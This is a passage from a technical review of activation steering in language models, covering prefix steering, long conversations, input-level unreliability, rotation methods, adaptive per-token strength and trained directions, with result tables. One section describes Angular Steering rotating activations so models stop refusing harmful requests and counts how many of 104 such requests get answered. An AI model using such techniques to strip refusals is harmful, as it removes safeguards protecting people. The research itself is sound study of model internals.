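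The maths results are the most surprising, because steering ended long before the model wrote its final answer and still affected how the model formatted it. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not show whether the words in between or the stored activations carried the effect. Researchers could test this by giving the steered model's opening words to an unsteered copy, which would compute its own keys and values. If the behaviour continued, the words alone would be enough to produce it.

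### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

Prefix steering uses ordinary vectors. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained vectors to work when added at a few prompt tokens. They trained the direction and strength together, so the user does not have to search for a strength afterwards.

They first compared positions, using ten AxBench concepts for each model. The table gives the best overall score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency, with the best concept score in brackets. Both scores range from 0 to 2, and the best overall score and best concept score may come from different training settings.

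| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

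Steering the whole prompt made the answers express the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall scores, so answer quality must have suffered. Steering the first two and last two tokens gave the best balance in all three models. In a larger test, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen, vectors trained to steer only the prompt scored 0.02 to 0.13 higher than vectors trained the same way to steer every token.

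The difference in capability was much larger. Bao and colleagues had the models answer shortened versions of GSM8K and MMLU while steering them toward AxBench concepts. The last column gives the overall steering score on the GSM8K answers.

| Model | Tokens steered | GSM8K | MMLU | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 79.0% | 54.0% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | All | 10.7% | 41.5% | 0.66 |
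| Gemma 2 2B | Four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 52.9% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 93.0% | 74.0% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | All | 8.6% | 54.2% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Four prompt tokens | 68.4% | 55.4% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 97.0% | 74.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | All | 6.6% | 41.1% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Four prompt tokens | 78.2% | 58.4% | 1.04 |

In the Gemma models, steering four tokens also gave lower steering scores, so weaker steering may explain some of the preserved accuracy. The GSM8K prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, which may have diluted the effect of so few steered tokens. In Qwen, prompt-only steering did better on all three measures, which weaker steering cannot explain.

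Steering every token has an advantage when the prompt works against the vector. When Bao and colleagues told the models to avoid the target concept, adding full-strength vectors to every token overrode the instruction most reliably, but it also greatly reduced benchmark accuracy.

They also warn that users cannot just move an ordinary vector to a few prompt tokens, because the best direction is different there and the strength must be searched for again. Zhu and Zhu did get good results from ordinary vectors on one token, after searching for a strength. This may be because they targeted refusal and politeness, which are broad behaviours that an opening phrase can establish, whereas an AxBench concept requires specific content that the answer might not otherwise contain.

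### Long conversations

Chat software can keep the KV cache between turns. If the user steers every generated token, the cache accumulates steered keys and values, and the model attends to them while also receiving the vector at each new token.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested the result in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B. The researchers ran 30 conversations for each method, covering five AxBench concepts, and kept the cache throughout. A judge rated whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. Arrows in the table run from the average of the first three turns to the average of the last three.

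| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Prompting | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

With CAA, the concept appeared as often as before, but the replies fell into repetitive loops. With prompting, the replies stayed fluent, but the concept faded. CCS, the method the paper introduces, removes the parts of a steering vector that reflect variation shared with other concepts. Its replies kept most of their fluency, so steering every token doesn't have to ruin a long conversation if the vector is good enough.

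The researchers chose the settings for each method on the first turn. CAA already made about a third of the replies disfluent at that point, and weaker steering might have lasted longer. The experiment also doesn't show that the cache caused the decline, since repetitive text stays in the conversation and can encourage more repetition. Recomputing the earlier turns without steering would separate the two causes.

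The decline was milder in Llama 3.3 70B, where *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steered the prompt as well as the replies. Coherence fell over ten turns with a fixed vector for compassion but not over five turns with one for honesty, though the honesty vector made the text more repetitive than the other methods did. Steering only the tokens that a classifier marked as misaligned kept coherence steady in both tests and caused less repetition. Steering only the start of each reply would also leave fewer steered tokens in the cache, but Zhu and Zhu tested this prefix steering only on single replies.

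## Why does the same setting succeed on some inputs and models and fail on others?

The same vector, at the same layer and strength, can move a model strongly toward the target behaviour on one input and away from it on another. Some inputs need more steering than others, and increasing the strength helps with those, but it worsens the result on inputs where steering has the opposite effect. In tests on multiple-choice questions, steering had the opposite effect on about a third of inputs, so choosing a better strength can solve only part of the problem.

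### What an average hides

If steering raises the behaviour score by 3 points on six prompts and lowers it by 2 points on four others, the average gain is 1 point, the same as if every prompt had gained 1 point. The average doesn't show that the score fell on four prompts, which matters to a user who needs the behaviour every time.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this variation input by input. They tested CAA on 40 sets of two-option questions, covering personality traits, political and religious views, and tendencies such as power-seeking. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they measured the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two answers:

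m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

This gap is the log-odds of one answer against the other. At a gap of 0 the two are equally likely, and at a gap of 2 the first is about seven times as likely. The researchers measured the gap at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour on that question.

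Steerability varied widely within every behaviour, and for several behaviours almost half of the questions had negative slopes. A random direction should also push about half of the questions each way, so a share near 50% suggests that the vector has no consistent relation to the behaviour, not that it encodes the opposite behaviour.

The choice of layer does not seem to explain the failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated their layer sweep on the behaviours that steered worst, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used. Changing the range of multipliers also made little difference to the overall pattern.

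### Answer letters and other accidents

Part of the variation came from question format. Steering often worked better when the matching answer was labelled with a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No".

This can split the results in two. Suppose, for example, that each unit of steering adds 1 to the gap by strengthening the behaviour, but also shifts the model toward the letter B by 2. The gap then grows by 3 when B is the matching answer and shrinks by 1 when A is. If each letter matches equally often, average steerability is 1, which looks like modest success even though the gap shrinks on half of the questions. Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters for some behaviours, including myopia.

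The letters A and B were balanced in the training examples, so the vector should not simply have encoded "B". The bias still remained, toward B for one kind of corrigibility and toward A for a test of self-awareness. It differs from a model's usual tendency to choose one letter, which would raise or lower the whole line without changing its slope.

These biases explained much of the variation for some behaviours but left most of it unexplained for others. Free text has no answer letters, so some of this unreliability may be specific to multiple-choice tests. But a vector could just as easily pick up other irrelevant features, such as length or tone, which would be harder to spot.

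### Predicting reliability from the training examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in the examples used to build the vector. They studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, steering at layer 13 with a multiplier of 1. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

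Their first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between a CAA vector and the individual differences it averages. For example, the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3) both have length 5, and their average, (4, 0), has a cosine of 0.8 with each. The differences (1, 4.9) and (1, −4.9) are also about 5 long, but their average, (1, 0), has a cosine of only 0.2 with each, so it describes neither well.

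The other predictor is how well the vector separates positive from negative activations. The researchers projected each activation onto the steering direction and calculated

d′ = (distance between the two means) / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

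In Braun's thesis, which extends this work, both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the steerability ranking of the 36 behaviours, with the average effect, and with the share of questions that moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. The two measures also correlate with each other, so they are not independent evidence. Bas and Novak found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples was not predictive. Braun's measures may have done better because both account for how much the examples vary, but the two studies also scored behaviour differently.

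Differences in intervention strength probably explain some of the correlation with average effect. If every difference has length L and their average cosine with the vector is c, the vector has length cL, because the components perpendicular to it cancel in the average. Braun found that the typical difference was about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. A multiplier of 1 therefore applied a much weaker intervention to the least steerable behaviours. Weak intervention is a poor explanation for the backward movement, however, because a longer vector in the same direction would usually move those questions further the wrong way.

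### Is one straight direction enough?

Braun concludes that CAA is too simple for many behaviours. It adds the same vector to every activation, which can work only if roughly the same change turns each negative example into a positive one. A single vector cannot match the differences between negative and positive training examples when those differences point in many directions.

More examples of the same kind would not help much. For most behaviours, a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Braun and colleagues therefore compared seven types of training prompt, which combined up to three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet all seven types had a positive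 average effect, none was clearly best, and each moved between 29% and 43% of questions in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others. Braun takes this as evidence that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data cannot fix this. In the same thesis, however, the individual questions that responded well differed much more between prompt types, and for some pairs of types the correlation was negative. If the behaviour's representation alone decided the outcome, the same questions should have failed each time, so this result counts against the strong form of Braun's claim.

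The experiments also don't show that every straight direction would fail. They tested only differences of means, and in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a trained direction produced about twice as much of the target concept. Braun also examined directions from trained classifiers, which separated even the least steerable behaviours with little or no overlap. This is weak evidence that those directions would steer well, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train each classifier, and each activation had 4,096 entries. With more dimensions than points, a classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

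The evidence is also correlational and comes from one model. A clear internal representation of a behaviour might produce both the agreement among examples and the reliable steering.

### New prompts and new models

A vector that works under one prompt may be weaker under another. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Behaviours that could be steered well without these instructions mostly still could be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. This is inconvenient for users, who often want steering where the model does not already behave as they wish.

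Behaviours that are easier to steer in one model tend to be easier to steer in others. Steerability in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77, so Tan and colleagues called steerability mostly a property of the dataset. Billa found a similar pattern for one-word answers. Logit-lens accuracy in Gemma 2 2B predicted which concepts would steer well in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also stresses the differences between kinds of behaviour.

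Even when the ranking is stable, one setting may not work everywhere. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in *Steering off Course*. Two of their methods, function vectors and task vectors, are closely related to CAA, which they did not test. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's antonym. The user adds it at one layer when the prompt contains no demonstrations. A task vector replaces the activation at one layer instead of adding to it.

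The benchmark is the model's accuracy when the prompt contains five demonstrations. The table shows the share of combinations of model and task in which the steered model's accuracy reached various fractions of that benchmark.

| Method | Half | Three-quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
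| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search covered strengths from 0.5 to 64 and between 2 and 1,024 heads. It found working settings for many combinations that had failed at the default strength of 1, so failure at a borrowed setting is weak evidence that a model can't be steered. But changing the heads also changes the direction of the vector, so strength explains only part of the improvement. The searched figures are also biased upward, because they are the best results from many settings on just 50 test items. Even with this bias, about a quarter of the combinations never reached half of the benchmark.

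Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern in the models' architecture or training that explained why steering worked better on some models than others. Instruction-tuned and other post-trained models did better than base models with function vectors but worse with task vectors, so the resistance to steering that Macocco and colleagues reported in instruction-tuned models may not apply to every method.

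### Too little strength or the wrong direction?

For a two-option question, the gap after steering is roughly

gap = m₀ + sα

where m₀ is the gap without steering and s is the question's own steerability. If m₀ is negative and s is positive, the answer changes once α exceeds −m₀/s. The table applies this to four invented questions, each of which the model at first answers against the target behaviour.

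| Question | Gap without steering (m₀) | Steerability (s) | Strength at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly undecided | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Firmly decided | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Barely responsive | −4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | No positive strength |

Suppose the text breaks down above a strength of 3. At a strength of 1, steering changes only the nearly undecided answer. A strength just above 2 also changes the firmly decided one, but it is four times the strength needed for the nearly undecided one. If damage grows with the square of the strength, as it does for small pushes in the simplified model, the nearly undecided answer suffers 16 times more damage than necessary. Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment showed the same conflict in free text, where the coefficient needed for one prompt turned the answer to another into gibberish.

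Setting the strength separately for each input could resolve that conflict. Vogels and colleagues do this, as does *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026). It would not help with the barely responsive question, which needs a direction or layer that gives it a steeper slope before the text breaks down. The reversed question would respond to a negative strength, but the same strength would push the other three the wrong way, so the user would have to know in advance which question was reversed.

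Braun argues that direction matters more than strength, because the lengths of the training differences vary by similar proportions in reliable and unreliable behaviours. This is good evidence that uneven lengths do not explain why some behaviours are less reliable. But the length of a difference does not measure how strongly the model favours its original answer. Two questions with differences of equal length could have gaps of −1 and −4, and would then need very different steering strengths even if the direction were perfect.

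## Can the damage be reduced by changing how the vector is applied?

Researchers have tried to reduce the damage by rotating activations instead of adding to them, by adapting the strength to each token, and by finding better steering directions. The evidence is strongest for steering only the tokens that need it. In one well-designed test, this lowered toxicity further for the same loss on neutral text, across a range of strengths. Trained directions also score much better than differences of means. Rotation mainly makes a good setting easier to find.

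A new method can look better than it is if it is compared with ordinary steering at a badly chosen strength. Suppose ordinary steering gives behaviour scores of 40, 60 and 70 at three strengths, with losses of 1, 4 and 9. A new method that scores 60 with a loss of 4 only matches ordinary steering at the middle strength, while one that scores 60 with a loss of 2 improves the trade-off. If ordinary steering were tested only at its highest strength, both new methods would seem to do far less damage. A fair test therefore has to tune the old and new methods equally well.

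### Rotating the activation

Because later layers respond mostly to an activation's direction, the method in *Angular Steering* changes the direction and keeps the length fixed. To control refusal, the researchers first define a plane in which to rotate:

1. They record activations at the last token of 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, at two points in every layer.
2. At each point, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction.
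3. They choose the candidate most similar to all the others, scale it to length 1 and call it b₁.
4. They find the direction along which the candidates vary most and make it perpendicular to b₁. This is b₂.

The user then chooses an angle θ, and the method replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − p + |p| × (cos θ × b₁ + sin θ × b₂)

where p is the part of h that lies in the plane and |p| is its length. Suppose p has coordinates (3, 4), and so a length of 5, while the rest of the activation has length 12. The whole activation then has length 13. An angle of 0° changes p to (5, 0), and 180° changes it to (−5, 0). The rest of the activation stays the same, and the total length is still 13. A single rotation can move this activation by at most 10, whereas addition has no such limit.

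An adaptive version rotates only the activations that already point toward b₁. The researchers tested it at 10° intervals on six Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As the angle increased, the models went from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back again, though Gemma changed least. Scores on six shortened benchmarks mostly stayed near their unsteered levels, except for Qwen2.5 3B, which did worse on all six between 160° and 280°. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text.

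The paper also tunes both adaptive rotation and addition, then compares how many of 104 harmful requests each method gets the models to answer. Across six models and three ways of scoring the answers, the two methods tied in 16 of 18 comparisons. Rotation won one of the other two by one request and the other by two.

The ties are not surprising, because both methods in this comparison worked in the plane that contains the activation and the steering vector. Adding a vector and then restoring the original length is a rotation in that plane, so some angle matches any such addition. The practical difference is that rotation requires searching for one angle between 0° and 360°, while addition required searching for a separate coefficient for each layer, with no upper limit.

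The fixed plane seems to make a poor choice of angle less harmful. In Qwen2.5 7B, the perplexity of the output averaged 2.1 over all angles with the fixed plane and 4.8 with the plane that addition uses. At the worst angles, it reached 2.7 with the fixed plane and 33.5 with the other, compared with 2.6 without steering. But these figures include many angles that no user would choose, and they are not a comparison of rotation with tuned addition at the same level of behaviour. The perplexity results also differ between models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed plane had the higher average, at 8.8 against 3.7, even though the paper associates the other plane with gibberish.

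### Does the length of the activation matter?

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of direction and length. They write an activation as

h = r × (c × s + √(1 − c²) × v)

Here r is the activation's length, s is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and c is the cosine between the activation and s. The vector v also has length 1 and points along the part of the activation perpendicular to s.

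Rotation changes the cosine from c to a target γ without changing r, whereas addition changes both. If an activation starts out perpendicular to the steering vector, reaching a cosine of 0.3 by addition takes a relative strength η of about 0.3 and makes the activation 5% longer. Reaching 0.5 takes an η of about 0.6 and makes it 15% longer, and reaching 0.7 takes an η of about 1 and makes it 40% longer.

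The study compares six methods, which differ in whether they keep the length and whether they bring every token to the same cosine.

| Method | What it does to each token | Keeps the length | Same cosine for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Adds the same vector | No | No |
| Renormalised CAA | Adds the same vector, then restores the length | Yes | No |
| Matched CAA | Adds as much of the vector as the token needs | No | Yes |
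| Spherical Steering | Rotates the token to the target cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Additive Spherical | Rotates the token by the same angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical with scaling | Rotates to the target, then multiplies the length by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering each at a single layer three-quarters of the way through. They used four datasets covering truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). All methods used the same difference-of-means direction, and the researchers set each method's strength to give the same average cosine. This comparison is fairer than most because no method turns the activations more than the others on average.

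The activations encoded the concepts almost entirely in their direction. Scaling every activation to length 1 changed the accuracy of linear probes by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

The length of the activations still affected the damage. The table gives results for Spherical Steering with activations at their original length and with activations made 20% longer. The perplexity ratio is the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text divided by the unsteered model's, and the gain is the average improvement in the target behaviour, in percentage points.

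| Target cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Gain, original length | Gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the longer activations had the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs and cut the average ratio of perplexity to its normal value by a factor of 1.8. But perplexity was still 84 times normal, which makes the model useless, and behaviour improved less than at 0.3. At 0.3 the trade-off was much better, but lengthening the activations made almost no difference. The study therefore gives good reason not to insist on a fixed length, but little practical reason to lengthen activations.

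Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. This seems doubtful, because lengthening the whole activation leaves the concept's share of it unchanged, and the next layer rescales it anyway. Another possible explanation is that later layers have less influence on a longer activation. The next component computes the same update regardless of its input's length, but that update changes the direction of a longer activation less. If strong steering makes the later updates unreliable, weakening them could help.

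Matched CAA, which lengthens activations as a by-product, was also much more stable than Spherical Steering at large cosines. But restoring the original length made little difference for ordinary CAA. Length therefore had a large effect only when a method forced every token to the same cosine.

The damage also depended on how the rotation was distributed across tokens. At high strengths, rotating every token's activation by the same angle did far more damage than renormalised CAA, although both methods preserve the activation's length. This may be partly due to the first token of the prompt. In Llama and Qwen models, its activation can be much longer than those of other tokens, so adding a fixed vector barely turns it, while rotating by a fixed angle turns it as much as any other. Many attention heads rely on the first token, so disturbing it could harm the whole text. The study did not test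 this explanation.

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) combines a rotation that preserves length with selection of the layers that best separate examples with the behaviour from examples without it. The results of Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that any advantage is more likely to come from choosing the layers than from preserving the length, but they steered only one layer in each model and so did not test layer selection.

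### Adapting the strength to each token

Prefix steering limits the damage by steering only tokens in certain positions. Other methods set the steering strength for each token based on its activation.

| Method | What it measures | How far it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | Distance from examples that show the behaviour | As far as possible without leaving their normal range |
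| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | Probability that the token belongs to unwanted text | That fraction of the full push |
| Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) | Position along the steering direction | To a fixed target, if the token is below a threshold |
| Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) | Position along the steering direction | In proportion to its distance below the threshold |

### Staying within the normal range

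In-Distribution Steering, the method of Vogels and colleagues, uses the manifold hypothesis to set the strength. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour and reduce them to the few dimensions in which they vary most. They then calculate each new activation's Mahalanobis distance from these examples, in which a deviation counts for more in directions where the examples vary little. The method uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within the distance that contains 95% of the examples.

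In one dimension, suppose the examples have an average of 10 and the limit allows values from 6 to 14. The method moves activations at 4, 12 and 15 to 14, by adding 10, adding 2 and subtracting 1. If no strength can bring an activation within the limit, the method picks the strength that brings it closest.

The rule steers to the far end of the normal range, so it does not use the smallest intervention that would work. It also steers tokens that already show the behaviour.

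Vogels and colleagues tested open-ended answers from six models. Their steering score looks at answers that lacked the desired behaviour and measures the share that steering corrected, after subtracting any it made worse. The table averages their results over the six models and compares the method with CAA at a fixed strength of 1.

| Task | Steering score, adaptive | Steering score, fixed | Perplexity, adaptive | Perplexity, fixed |
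|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.06 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Myopia | 0.52 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Refusal | 0.86 | 0.84 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

The adaptive method looks much better on the first two tasks, but it also used stronger steering. In Gemma 2 2B, its average strength was about 2.6 times that of fixed CAA for hallucination and four times for myopia. For refusal, it was only 1.5 times as large, and fixed steering did almost as well. On refusal, fixed steering at a strength of 1 also had lower perplexity than the adaptive method in all six models and a higher steering score in three.

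Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed strengths, 1 and 1.5. A higher fixed strength might have matched the adaptive method on hallucination and myopia, so the results do not show that the adaptive method has a better trade-off curve.

A rule that sets the strength automatically is still useful. In Llama 3.2 1B, raising the fixed strength from 1 to 1.5 reduced the refusal score from 0.73 to 0.05. In-Distribution Steering, which adapts the strength, scored 0.63 on the same task with the same settings that the researchers used for every model and dataset. A user with no time to search for a fixed strength would probably do better with In-Distribution Steering.

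### Leaving neutral text alone

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gate to decide which tokens need steering. At each steered layer, they train a small classifier to separate 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones, using each sentence's average activation. While the model writes, the classifier estimates the probability g that a token's activation belongs to toxic text. The new activation is then

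h′ = (1 − g) × h + g × (steered activation)

With ordinary addition, this multiplies the strength by g. If the user sets a strength of 2, a token with g = 0.9 is steered at strength 1.8, and one with g = 0.05 at strength 0.1. If the classifier cannot separate the two kinds of text, g stays near 0.5, and the method becomes ordinary steering at about half strength.

The researchers added the gate to three steering methods: CAA, ITI and LinEAS, which trains its changes to all layers together. They varied the strength from 0 to 10 with and without the gate, and measured toxicity on prompts designed to provoke it. They measured damage by perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU. At any given level of toxicity, the gated versions had lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy. Because the ungated methods had the same search over strengths, this is direct evidence that the gate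 improves the trade-off curve.

The next table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. Each arrow points from the result without the gate to the result with it.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% → 8.6% | 4.5% → 3.5% | 14.2% → 9.8% |
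| ITI | 16.5% → 11.8% | 7.0% → 3.2% | 18.8% → 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% → 4.0% | 6.5% → 2.3% | 15.6% → 12.8% |

Within the same limits, CAA with the gate also reduced toxicity more than three other methods that adapt to the input (CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer) in all three models.

The measures of damage favor this method because the gate should stay mostly closed on Wikipedia and MMLU, which contain little toxic text. The results show that the gate protects inputs that do not need steering, but they provide less evidence of how well the model writes when the gate is open.

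In one test, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the start of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. Ordinary CAA at a strength of 1 made it continue with computer code. With the gate, it continued the story normally even at a strength of 2. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model avoided bananas but wrote disjointed text, including "He lives in the file".

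A gate is therefore most useful for suppressing something that appears only occasionally and a classifier can detect. It would offer much less protection when the user wants a new style in every reply, because it would have to stay open most of the time.

### Steering only below a threshold

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* introduces two methods, StTP and StMP, that steer only tokens on the wrong side of a threshold. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest responses supplies both the steering direction and the threshold m. For a token at position ρ along that direction, the rules are:

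- StTP: if ρ is below m, move the token to the target μ + ασ, where μ is the average position of honest responses and σ is their standard deviation.
- StMP: if ρ is below m, push the token by 2α(m − ρ). When α = 1, this reflects the token to the other side of the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the StTP target is 9. StTP pushes a token at 3 by 6 and a token at 4 by 5. StMP with α = 1 pushes them by 4 and 2. Neither method changes a token at 7, which a fixed vector would push as far as the others.

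The researchers compared both methods with a fixed vector in Llama 3.3 70B, using system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. They tested every layer, with five coefficients for the fixed vector and seven for each new method. For each of the three, they chose the setting with the highest trait score that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved, unsteered model. The table shows the results with steering at every token, on a scale from 0 to 100.

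| Method | Honesty | Coherence (honesty test) | Compassion | Coherence (compassion test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Neither new method beats the fixed vector on both the trait and coherence. For compassion, the three methods could lie on a single trade-off curve, since each gain in coherence comes with a loss in compassion.

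The evidence for the new methods is stronger on capability. On MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, StMP preserved capability best, while the fixed vector lowered all three scores. But StMP raised honesty by 38 points, compared with 51 for the fixed vector, so weaker steering may explain part of the difference in capability. StTP also largely preserved capability, except when it steered Llama toward honesty, where neutral tokens fell near or below its threshold. Comparing the methods at equal honesty would show how much the mirror rule itself helps.

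The methods were tuned fairly evenly, but the fixed vector had a small disadvantage because it was tried only at whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5. Its best coefficient for compassion was 2, so a value such as 1.5 might have given a better balance. According to the paper, the fixed vector's results also worsened sharply with small changes in layer or coefficient, while StTP and StMP worked over a wider range of settings.

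Selective steering moved the tokens it changed a long way. For honesty, the chosen StTP target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. These standard deviations are for whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens, but the target was still far from typical. StMP used α = 4, so it pushed each token it changed by eight times that token's distance from the threshold. Even so, the text's average position along the honesty direction moved only about a third as far as with the fixed vector. StTP matched the fixed vector's honesty score despite this smaller shift, which suggests that much of the fixed vector's push was unnecessary.

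Both methods also worked on tasks unlike the training examples. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, StTP raised honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%, and StMP raised it to 75.5%. In Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive their crewmates, the researchers steered only the impostors toward honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. These results show that the honesty direction generalises, but they don't show that applying it with the new rules works better than applying it as a fixed vector.

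### Training a better direction

A difference of means takes no account of the damage that a push will do. Xu and colleagues designed SPLIT, their training method, to do so. For each question, it uses an answer that expresses the concept and one that expresses the opposite. If L₊ and L₋ are the steered model's cross-entropies on these answers, training minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ × max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

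The constants λ₊, λ₋ and γ set the weight of each term. In this formula, θ is a margin, not an angle.

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which preserves what Xu and colleagues call utility. The positive vector is trained on negative answers too because a fluent negative review still shows that the model can write reviews. The last term increases the preference for the positive answer, L₋ − L₊, until it reaches the margin. With a margin of 2, a preference of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.5γ, and any preference above 2 gives none. Training is therefore not pushed to keep strengthening the concept at the expense of everything else.

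The researchers compared SPLIT with the difference of means and two other training methods. SFT trains the vector on the desired answers, and RePS trains it to prefer one answer over another. The table gives results for ten AxBench concepts. The concept score and the overall score both run from 0 to 2, and the overall score combines the concept score with instruction following and fluency.

| Vector | Gemma 2 9B, concept | Gemma 2 9B, overall | Qwen2.5 7B, concept | Qwen2.5 7B, overall |
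|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Difference of means | 1.16 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SFT | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.65 |

Training made a large difference, but the choice of training method mattered less. SPLIT's overall score was 0.09 higher than RePS's in Gemma and only 0.01 higher in Qwen, too little to tell them apart on ten concepts. The advantage of training over the difference of means was even clearer on a test of agreement with psychopathic statements, where an unsteered model scores 50%. SPLIT scored 99% in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, while the difference of means scored 53% and 55%.

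Each score comes from a single setting, so the table does not show the trade-off curves. A poorly chosen strength may partly explain why difference of means scored low. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Yang and colleagues also compared each method at its best strength and found that trained directions produced much more of the concept for a similar loss of fluency.

### Removing the costly parts of a vector

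Another way to improve a direction is to remove the components that do the most damage relative to the behaviour they add. When the strength is small, the damage grows with its square, at a rate given by the curvature of the loss along that direction.

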